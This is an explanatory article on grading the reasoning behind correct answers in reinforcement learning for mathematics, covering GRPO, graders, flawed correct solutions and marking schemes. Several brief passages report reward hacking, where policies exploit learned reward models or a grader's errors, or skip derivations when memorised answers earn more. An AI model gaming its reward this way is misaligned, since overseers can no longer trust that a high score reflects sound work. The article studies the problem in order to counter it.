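# Grading the reasoning behind correct answers in reinforcement learning

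## How models are rewarded for answers and for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that received higher rewards. Developers use it to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The language model being trained is called the policy. Each of its attempts at a problem is a solution, which consists of reasoning and a final answer. The grader is the program or model that scores solutions.

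In the standard setup, the grader checks only the final answer and gives an outcome reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A growing body of work tries to make the reward depend on the reasoning as well. Most of this work is on mathematics, where people can check both the answer and the reasoning.

### Three solutions with the same answer

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a short word problem that will serve as an example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a policy produces these three solutions:

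- Unsupported answer: "The problem contains a 2 and a 7. Multiplying them gives 14, so the numerator is 14."
- Solution with a gap: "Let the numerator be x. The denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Therefore x = 14."
- Complete solution: "Let the numerator be x. The denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Check: 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 = 2/5."

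Multiplying 2 by 7 works here by luck. If the denominator were 6 less than 4 times the numerator, the right numerator would be 4, but the same trick would give 12. The solution with a gap contains nothing false, but it omits the algebra that turns the equation into an answer. Both are flawed correct solutions, which reach the right answer with at least one step invalid or missing. Strong models produce them too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested models on 32 questions chosen because a baseline model had given such solutions to them. It reports flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

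An outcome reward gives each of the three solutions a 1. To tell them apart, the grader needs a reasoning score, which measures how sound and complete the reasoning is, regardless of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate yes-or-no variables, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The outcome reward is the answer variable.

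### From rewards to a changed policy

How the reward changes the policy depends on the training algorithm. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes the GRPO training loop in detail. A brief outline follows.

1. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often eight or sixteen, with some randomness so that they differ. The software records the probability that the policy gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote.
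2. The grader assigns each solution a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A limit, typically around 20% in either direction, stops any one batch from pushing a token's probability too far.

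The updated policy then generates the next group of solutions. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Because every solution in the group addresses the same problem, this comparison also accounts for difficulty. One success among eight attempts at a hard problem is rewarded well above the average, while one failure among eight at an easy problem falls well below it.

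The formula for the advantage of a solution with reward r is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Take eight solutions to the fraction problem: the three above, which are right, and five that are wrong. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation of three ones and five zeros is √(3 × 5)/8, about 0.484. Each right solution gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77.

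With an outcome reward, GRPO assigns the same number to every token in the solution. The tokens for multiplying 2 by 7 get +1.29, and so do the tokens for the algebra. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

An outcome reward favors sound reasoning on average, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues prove that when this holds, and the group of solutions is large and contains both right and wrong answers, sound solutions have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative one. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound solutions and 30% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. The mean reward is then 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the average advantage is about +0.61 for sound solutions and −0.61 for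 unsound ones. But the reward depends only on the answer, so an unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets an advantage of about +0.82, the same as a sound solution that does.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight answers is all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 50%, and about 66% when p is 5% or 95%.

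Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. At a group size of 64, 17% would still give none, including the 11.2% that the model had solved either every time or never. Bay and Yearick also prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of the update from a problem is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The standard deviation is highest when half the answers are correct (0.5), nearly as high when three out of eight are correct (0.48), and lower when only one out of eight is correct (0.33).

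A group whose solutions are all right or all wrong gives no training signal, which can look like a fault. Verma describes a run on hard competition problems in which 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The run was nearly cancelled before it became clear that every solution in those groups was wrong and that the policy was learning steadily from the mixed groups. *DAPO* (2025) avoids unanimous groups by drawing extra problems and discarding those whose solutions are all right or all wrong, until the batch contains only mixed groups. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight easy and hard problems get, but unanimous groups still give no signal.

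Neither change helps with a group of eight correct answers when four of them have flawed reasoning. An outcome reward gives all eight the same score, so DAPO discards the group. If the reward also includes a score for reasoning, the rewards differ and the model can learn from the group.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer-matching rule, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, describes rewards of this type for the R1-Zero version. The policy had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and its reward was the sum of a term for accuracy and a term for following the format. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. This exploitation is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward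 without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. Answer-matching rules take little compute and are hard to exploit, but they do not score the reasoning.

A step scorer, called a process reward model in most papers, rates the reasoning one step at a time. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. It outputs the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.10, the score is 0.08. Longer solutions also score lower at the same probability per step, so twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.36. Step scorers learn from imperfect labels, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns against naively relying on them as the main reward, because a policy can learn to exploit their systematic errors.

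Comparisons between rewarding final answers and rewarding reasoning steps go back to 2022. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two approaches led to similar rates of wrong answers on grade-school word problems. However, human raters found a reasoning error behind 12.4% of the right answers from a policy trained on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% with step-level feedback. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues showed that, on harder competition problems, a step scorer was better at picking a right solution from many candidates than a scorer trained on final answers, reaching 78.2% on a 500-problem test. They did not use the step scorer to train the policy, so their result is about selecting solutions.

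The third kind of grader is a general language model instructed to judge the solution. In the simplest version, it is asked only whether the reasoning is sound. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model this way to measure reasoning after training, not to reward it. Other graders use a marking scheme (called a rubric in papers), a written list of what earns or loses credit. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe the usual way to calculate the score. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The grader decides which criteria the solution meets, adds up their weights, and divides by the total of the positive weights.

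A marking scheme for the fraction problem might give 3 for setting up the equation, 2 for showing the algebra that solves it, and −1 for combining numbers without a reason. The complete solution scores 5/5, or 1. The solution with a gap scores 3/5, or 0.6, and the unsupported answer scores −1/5, or −0.2. Plesner and colleagues use such schemes for medical, legal and financial questions, where there is often no single answer to match. Their scores mix content with other qualities, so they are better evidence about marking schemes in general than about grading a chain of deductions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single total gives every part of a response the same signal and can reward visible effort, such as rechecking, that does not improve the answer.

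Some reasoning is regular enough for an ordinary program to grade. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the policy writes in a fixed structure, a parser extracts its claims, and the program checks each claim against rules or a solver's output. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the results, and no language model is used for grading. This method requires a domain where such checks exist and a policy that keeps to the format.

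Graders can also be combined. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes running a program's tests first and then using a learned judge to assess the explanation.

### False accepts and false rejects

A grader makes a false accept when it passes bad reasoning and a false reject when it fails sound reasoning. The same two errors occur with answers, where they are easier to count. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular answer-matching rules on solutions to problems from four mathematical training sets. The answers a rule accepted were right more than 99% of the time, but the rules rejected about 14% of right answers on average, typically because they were written differently from the key, as with "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives an algebraic example in which a rule that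 compares character strings can reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the key has the equal expression (6 − e²)/(6e²).

A false reject penalizes a correct solution as well as denying it credit. In the group of eight above, suppose the rule wrongly rejects the complete solution because of how its answer is written. Two rewards of 1 remain, the mean drops to 0.25, and the complete solution now has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes that solution less likely, while the unsupported answer's advantage rises to +1.73.

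The 99% figure also needs care because it applies to answers, not reasoning. A rule that checks answers perfectly accepts "2 × 7 = 14" every time. If the rule is used to judge reasoning, every flawed solution with a correct answer is a false accept.

Research papers use the term "false positive" in two ways. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) and in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, it means a right answer with faulty reasoning. In *Checking the Checkers*, it means an error by the grader. The two meanings give different rates. Suppose that 10 of 100 right answers have faulty reasoning, and that a grader of reasoning catches 8 of the 10 and passes the other 2. Wang and colleagues divide flawed solutions by right answers, which gives a false positive rate of 10%. The grader's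 false positive rate is the share of flawed solutions it passes, which is 2 of 10, or 20%.

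## Deciding whether reasoning needs a reward of its own

Grading reasoning takes more work than checking an answer against a key, and the grader makes errors. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often a policy reaches right answers through bad reasoning, and on how much of that bad reasoning an outcome reward alone removes.

### How flawed reasoning reaches a right answer

Yuan, Mang and colleagues, in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning by type of flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an outcome reward and collected four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had still produced the right answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions, and the team revised the list to fit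 their findings.

| Type of flaw | What happens | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The policy uses an operation without checking its conditions | It divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | The policy tests a few cases and asserts a general rule, which happens to be true | It sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes the same for every n | 21 |
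| Miracle step | The right expression appears after invalid or disconnected steps | It writes x = 1003 after several confused lines | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | The policy adds an unproved assumption that happens to hold | It assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle of largest area is | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | A mistake does not affect the answer | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

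Some of these flaws are more serious than others. One extra line fixes the division by x, but a miracle step requires a new derivation. Coincidences and miracle steps account for 43 of the 131 cases.

Coincidences can be hard to spot. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of a three-step process and ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The policy undid only six steps, or two rounds, when it should have undone six rounds. But two rounds of this process bring any point back to where it was, so undoing two rounds gives the same answer as undoing six.

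Human annotators found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 right answers from this policy, or 38%.

In a miracle step, the right expression appears with no visible source. To look for one, Yuan and colleagues made the policy give a final answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most probable answers. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83% of problems where the policy had produced a miracle step and 63% of those where its reasoning had other flaws.

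Random guessing does not explain this. Answers in the AIME, one of the competitions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Yuan and colleagues think the policy memorized some answers during pretraining and jumps to them when a derivation fails, but they call the link correlational, and other explanations are possible. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also contained 1012, 675 and 1350, which could come from a rough calculation as easily as from memory. The taxonomy also includes only 21 miracle steps, so a gap of 20 percentage points may reflect about four problems.

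### Rates in stronger models

On the same team's 32 chosen questions, reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The team chose only questions that the small policy had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but with flawed reasoning every time it was right. These rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary problems. Each model also gave only one solution per question, and o4-mini wrote so tersely that some of its apparent flaws may be steps it left out.

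One of the questions is how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found a pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared the first pair the only one. The answer is right, but a sound solution would show that the left side is never smaller than the right and that they are equal only at a = 1/2, b = 1.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement for newer models in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and counted how many right answers came from guessing, searching or recalling a formula when the problem called for a derivation. These shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 21.2% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, included as a weaker reference. Across all solutions,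 right and wrong, the share using shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to count shortcuts, and compared its verdicts with labels from PhD-level experts. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their reported shortcut rates are lower bounds. This is true for the labeled sample, in which about a third of the solutions were shortcuts. But if the same error rates applied to a model that took shortcuts in only 10% of its solutions, the panel would flag about 21% of them as shortcuts.

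A shortcut in this sense can also be sound. In one problem, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory they wanted to test, but a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer. Conversely, when they ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with right answers, it reported errors in 53% of those that took no shortcut. Their figures are evidence that current models often skip the intended derivation, but weaker evidence about how often the reasoning is invalid.

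Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. On the hardest problems, the strictest instruction lowered the share of right answers from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share with both a right answer and a proper derivation fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models had mostly used shortcuts where they had no derivation. On olympiad mathematics, one version of the instruction raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that discouraging shortcuts helps most when the models can find a sound solution.

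The newest models are more open about the gaps in their work. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) asked models to try to prove false statements drawn from recent research. In the August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed to have a proof. On a companion test of final answers, the model presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Dekoninck and colleagues did not grade the reasoning behind its right answers, so these results do not show how often that reasoning was flawed.

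### The case for outcome reward alone

Wen and colleagues argue that an outcome reward already teaches sound reasoning. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- p is the share of the policy's solutions whose reasoning is sound.
- α is the probability that a sound solution reaches the right answer.
- β is the probability that an unsound solution does.

Apart from the earlier conditions on the group, the theorem assumes only that α is greater than β. The proof is short. A sound solution earns an average reward of α and an unsound one earns β, so the average over the group is

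μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Subtracting μ from each and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the average advantages:

- sound solutions: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound solutions: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

Since α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative. Training therefore makes sound solutions more likely on average, and p rises. Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between them and make p rise faster.

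To test this, they needed a measure that takes the reasoning into account. The usual measure, pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) It is a form of verified pass rate, the share of problems that a policy solves with both a right answer and reasoning that a judge accepts as sound. If G solutions to a problem include C right answers, of which D also have sound reasoning, the formulas are

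pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K)/(G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K)/(G choose K)

where "n choose K" is the number of ways to pick K items from n. Take the eight solutions to the fraction problem, of which three are right and one is complete. For K = 4, pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or 93%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%.

The choice of measure matters because earlier studies had found that outcome-reward training improves pass@1, but that the base model often catches up on pass@K when K, the number of attempts, is large. Some researchers concluded that training only helps a model find solutions faster when the base model could already produce them. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with outcome rewards. The base model caught up on pass@K, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result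 is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

All of this depends on the 8-billion-parameter judge, which checked each solution three times. Repeated checks help with random errors but not with a consistent bias, and language models are biased towards accepting flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, broke the reasoning in correct solutions while keeping the right answer, for example by deleting an essential step or shuffling the order. GPT-5 recognized 51.6% of the broken solutions as flawed, and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, recognized 83.4%. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched, and excused or overlooked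 the flaw.

A lenient judge distorts a verified pass rate most when K is large, because one false accept marks the problem as solved. Yuan and colleagues' judge passed 8 of the 152 flawed solutions above (about 5%). If a policy produces 20 solutions to a problem that all have correct answers but flawed reasoning, a judge with that error rate has roughly a 66% chance of passing at least one, assuming independent errors. The same judge also failed 41 of 251 sound solutions, which lowers the verified pass rate. Leniency probably does not explain Wen and colleagues' result. They found on inspection that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, so a lenient judge would mainly have raised the base model's score.

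The wider dispute continues. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, with one named exception, no update can raise pass@1 and also beat the base model's pass@K at every K. The theorem is about pass@K, so it does not directly contradict a result about CoT-Pass@K. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that outcome-reward training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that outcome rewards do not reliably make the written reasoning easier to verify.

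### Testing the theorem with numbers

The theorem is about averages, and an average can hide a good deal. Suppose that 30% of a policy's solutions are sound (p = 0.3), that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), and that unsound ones do so 30% of the time (β = 0.3). Out of 100 solutions:

| Reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 27 | 3 |
| Unsound | 21 | 49 |
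| Advantage of each | +1.04 | −0.96 |

The average advantage is +0.84 for sound solutions and −0.36 for unsound ones, as the theorem predicts. But 21 of the 48 right answers (44%) have unsound reasoning, and each of those 21 gets an advantage of +1.04. The average for unsound reasoning is negative only because most of it leads to wrong answers.

This limits how much the outcome reward can raise the share of sound solutions. If training changes each solution's probability only according to that solution's own reward, the 27 sound right answers and the 21 unsound ones become more likely at the same rate. When the wrong answers are gone, 56% of the solutions are sound and 44% are unsound. The sound share has nearly doubled, so the theorem holds, but learning stops because every reward is now 1.

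Real training does better than this because what a policy learns on one problem affects the others, and a valid method usually carries over better than a lucky coincidence. When Wen and colleagues repeated a published training recipe, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of the solutions still had flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, right answers increased faster than sound reasoning did.

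The assumption that α is greater than β can also fail, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a policy has memorized the answers to many of its training problems, so its unsound solutions reach the correct answer 80% of the time, while its sound derivations are long and a slip makes the final answer wrong 40% of the time. With p still at 0.3, sound solutions have an average advantage of −0.32 and unsound ones +0.14, so the outcome reward trains the policy to skip the derivation. Yuan and colleagues' probing test gives some reason to think this could happen, at least on problems that resemble the pretraining data.

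### When grading reasoning is worth its cost

Grading reasoning can take a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that having a strong model score every step would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of twenty steps each. They reduced this to one call per problem by having the strong model write a marking scheme and training a small model to apply it. Another drawback is that graders can reject sound reasoning.

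Guessable answers are the clearest reason to reward reasoning separately. The table shows the share of correct answers that would have unsound reasoning if every unsound solution ended in a blind guess and sound solutions were correct 90% of the time.

| Answer format | 90% of solutions sound | 30% sound | 5% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 3% | 39% | 84% |
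| True or false | 6% | 56% | 91% |

On easy problems the answer format hardly matters, because most solutions are sound. On hard multiple-choice problems, most of the right answers are guesses, and an outcome reward reinforces them all. Real policies do not guess blindly, so the top row is too optimistic for a model that can recall or estimate answers.

Changing the question is often easier than grading the reasoning. For example, a multiple-choice problem can become an open-ended one. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) rewrote olympiad problems for a benchmark, in one case replacing a general n with a specific value to make the pattern harder to guess. The same changes would help in training, unless the policy has found a valid-looking trick that works on the whole family of problems.

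Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so for a proof in ordinary language, any useful reward has to come from judging the argument. Skill at finding answers is also a poor guide to skill at writing proofs. In tests from late 2025 by Luong and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 65.6% on olympiad problems with short answers, 59.0% on basic proofs and 20.0% on advanced ones. Harder problems explain part of that drop, but o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 on short answers (67.9%) and lower on advanced proofs (11.4%).

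Formal proofs avoid the difficulty. In Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, a program verifies every step, so a reward of 1 for an accepted proof already covers the reasoning. But formal proofs are harder to produce. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5% of Dekoninck and colleagues' research-level questions correctly but proved only 35.8% of the statements in their Lean benchmark. The best model on that benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2%.

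The last case is any use in which people rely on the explanation. A flawed derivation may do no harm if a user needs only a number and can check it, but a student who asks for help with a proof needs the argument itself. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, reports that human experts judged about 81% of GPT-5's proofs correct, but fewer than a third of the proofs from each of the other models tested. Students using the other models would usually get a wrong or incomplete argument and have no reliable way to tell.

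## Defining the levels of credit

A grader that scores reasoning needs defined levels, and whether two graders give the same solution the same score depends largely on how those levels are worded. The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* guide describes two ways to write them. In a markband, each level describes the work as a whole, and the examiner picks the level that fits best. An analytic markscheme divides the total marks among the parts of the expected answer, and the examiner adds up the marks earned. Scales for grading language models follow the same two patterns.

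### Three scales

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use three levels to train a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. Their wording is the same for every problem:

- 1 if the solution is "completely correct, with all steps executed properly and clearly demonstrated"
- 0.5 if it is "generally correct, but with some details omitted or minor errors"
- 0 if it does not address the problem, "contains fatal errors, or has severe omissions"

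If the problem asks for an answer, the solution must also prove that the answer is right. The difficult part is telling a minor omission from a severe one. An omission is minor if a competent reader could fill the gap in a line or two from what is already on the page, and severe if filling it needs a new idea.

The 0–7 scale comes from mathematical olympiads. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, gave a language model general descriptions of each score, several of which refer to the repair needed:

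| Score | Level | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Perfect | Every statement is true and every case is covered |
| 6 | Nearly perfect | A full solution with trivial slips |
| 5 | Mostly correct | One gap that needs a modest but real repair |
| 4 | Substantial progress | The central idea is there, but significant work is missing or wrong |
| 3 | Partial progress | A non-obvious lemma, or a substantial part of the problem, is proved |
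| 2 | Minor progress | A useful observation or an easy special case |
| 1 | Trace of understanding | A relevant definition, diagram or theorem |
| 0 | No progress | Irrelevant, fundamentally flawed or blank |

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* scores solutions from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme specific to each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, with criteria aimed at the flaws listed in the paper's taxonomy. A scheme may require the solution to check the conditions of an operation, prove that a pattern holds in general, or connect each step to the one before. A 6 might therefore reflect a missing case in one problem and an unproved lemma in another.

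### What another level buys and costs

A finer scale separates solutions that a coarser one scores the same. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had the model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems and used different graders to pick the best proof for each problem. Experts scored the proofs out of 7. Those picked by a grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, and those picked by a 0–7 grader averaged 4.14. Picking the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. The 0–7 grader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and its score was the median of five runs, so the finer scale may explain only part of the difference.

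Adding levels of credit makes graders agree less often, as a simple model shows. Suppose two graders' impressions of a solution differ by 5% of the full range, and solutions are spread evenly from worthless to perfect. The graders give different scores whenever a boundary between levels falls between their impressions.

| Scale | Boundaries | Solutions scored differently | Size of each difference |
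|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 | 10% | 1/2 of the range |
| 0–7 | 7 | 35% | 1/7 of the range |
| 0–10 | 10 | 50% | 1/10 of the range |

The average difference is 5% of the range on all three scales. Having more levels makes disagreements more frequent but smaller, and the levels take more work to define and apply. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues chose four levels for their own annotations because they expected 0–7 scores to be less consistent and to take considerably more effort. Their levels correspond to 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7 on the olympiad scale.

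Ma and colleagues kept all eight scores but worked to make the grading consistent. Two experts first graded 108 solutions independently, discussed their differences and refined the rules. In the main dataset, more than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When the scores were further apart, the experts had to agree on one of four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7).

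Agreement within one point is a loose standard. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) converts the same scores to pass or fail with a pass mark of 6, so scores of 5 and 6 agree within one point but give opposite verdicts. Grading with only two levels also appears to produce errors. The paper cites an estimate that human labelers were right 90.4% of the time on another large set of proofs, each marked correct or incorrect.

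Graders for the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, avoid many of the hardest decisions by rarely using the middle of its 0–10 scale. In *A Conversation About the Putnam Competition* (Kedlaya, Savitt and Walden, 2017), Kedlaya, who had graded for it, says that graders use only 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 and very rarely break this unofficial rule. Walden, who was on the problem-writing committee, says that scores from 3 to 7 were no longer forbidden but were still discouraged, and that a few would appear that year.

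Kedlaya's understanding was that this gap saves time, since graders mark about 3,000 papers in a weekend. It also suits the problems, which usually depend on one key idea. A student who finds the idea and expresses it properly gets 8 to 10, and other students get 0 to 2. Few solutions fall near the boundary, so graders seldom have to argue about it. Small differences still count at the top, where a 9 is roughly a full solution with a small calculation error near the end or a minor justification missing. The same gap would work badly for a problem with several independent steps, because many solutions would be half finished.

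### Making the answer mark depend on the method

Examiners have long had to grade correct answers that have no supporting work. The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics analysis and approaches paper 1 TZ1 HL markscheme* (2021) divides credit into M marks for attempting a correct method, A marks for an answer or for accuracy, and R marks for clear reasoning. An A mark often depends on the M marks before it.

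For the earlier fraction problem, whose answer is 14, a scheme of this kind could give one M mark for setting up the equation, one M mark for a method of solving it, and one A mark for the answer, available only with both M marks. The complete solution scores 3, the solution with a gap scores 1, and "2 × 7 = 14" scores 0. If the answer mark were independent, the last two would score 2 and 1. Making the answer mark depend on the method marks removes credit for a lucky answer even if nobody foresaw the trick that produced it, whereas a penalty for combining numbers without a reason catches only that trick.

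The same markscheme allows follow-through marks for correct work that uses a wrong result from an earlier part, so a solution can earn credit for sound reasoning even when its final answer is wrong. When the question states the answer, as in "show that x = 14", all the marks are for the argument.

SQA's *NH Mathematics Paper 1 2026 Braille Marking Instrns* (2026) tells Scottish examiners to reward the skills a candidate demonstrates and never to deduct marks for errors or omissions. This rule is simple to apply, but under it a false claim lowers the score only if it takes the place of a step that would have earned marks. A reasoning score is supposed to measure soundness, so it also needs deductions or caps.

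### Writing the marking scheme

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro use each problem's official solution to write a marking scheme. They based their instructions to the model on advice from Evan Chen, who writes marking schemes for an American olympiad. Each scheme lists checkpoints that earn points, arguments that earn nothing, and deductions. At least four of the seven points go to the critical steps. The scheme labels every checkpoint as additive or subject to a maximum, so that graders add up the points in the same way.

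In their published example, the task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. A solution earns 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials are missing the same coefficient, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct. A solution that stops after the second checkpoint gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed final lemma gets at most 5. Merely naming theorems or testing particular polynomials earns no points.

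Experts judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality, but scores still depend on the particular scheme used. When Ma and colleagues had the same model write new schemes from the same instructions, the average gap between an o3 grader's scores and the experts' rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. Some increase was to be expected because the experts had used the original schemes, so the larger gap doesn't show that the new schemes were worse.

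RefGrader tries to match the scheme to the method that the solution uses. It works in five steps:

1. A language model sorts reference solutions from an online forum into groups that share the same main ideas.
2. It finds the group closest to the solution being graded.
3. It breaks the reference solution into two to five main steps, each with smaller steps inside it.
4. It divides seven points among the main steps, in whole numbers, and sets rules for partial credit within each.
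5. It looks for errors and contradictions with the reference, then applies the scheme.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 do not depend on the solution being graded, so their results can be reused. In one version, the model also rates how hard each main step is to think of, and harder steps get more points. Another version gives points for intermediate results, however the solution reached them.

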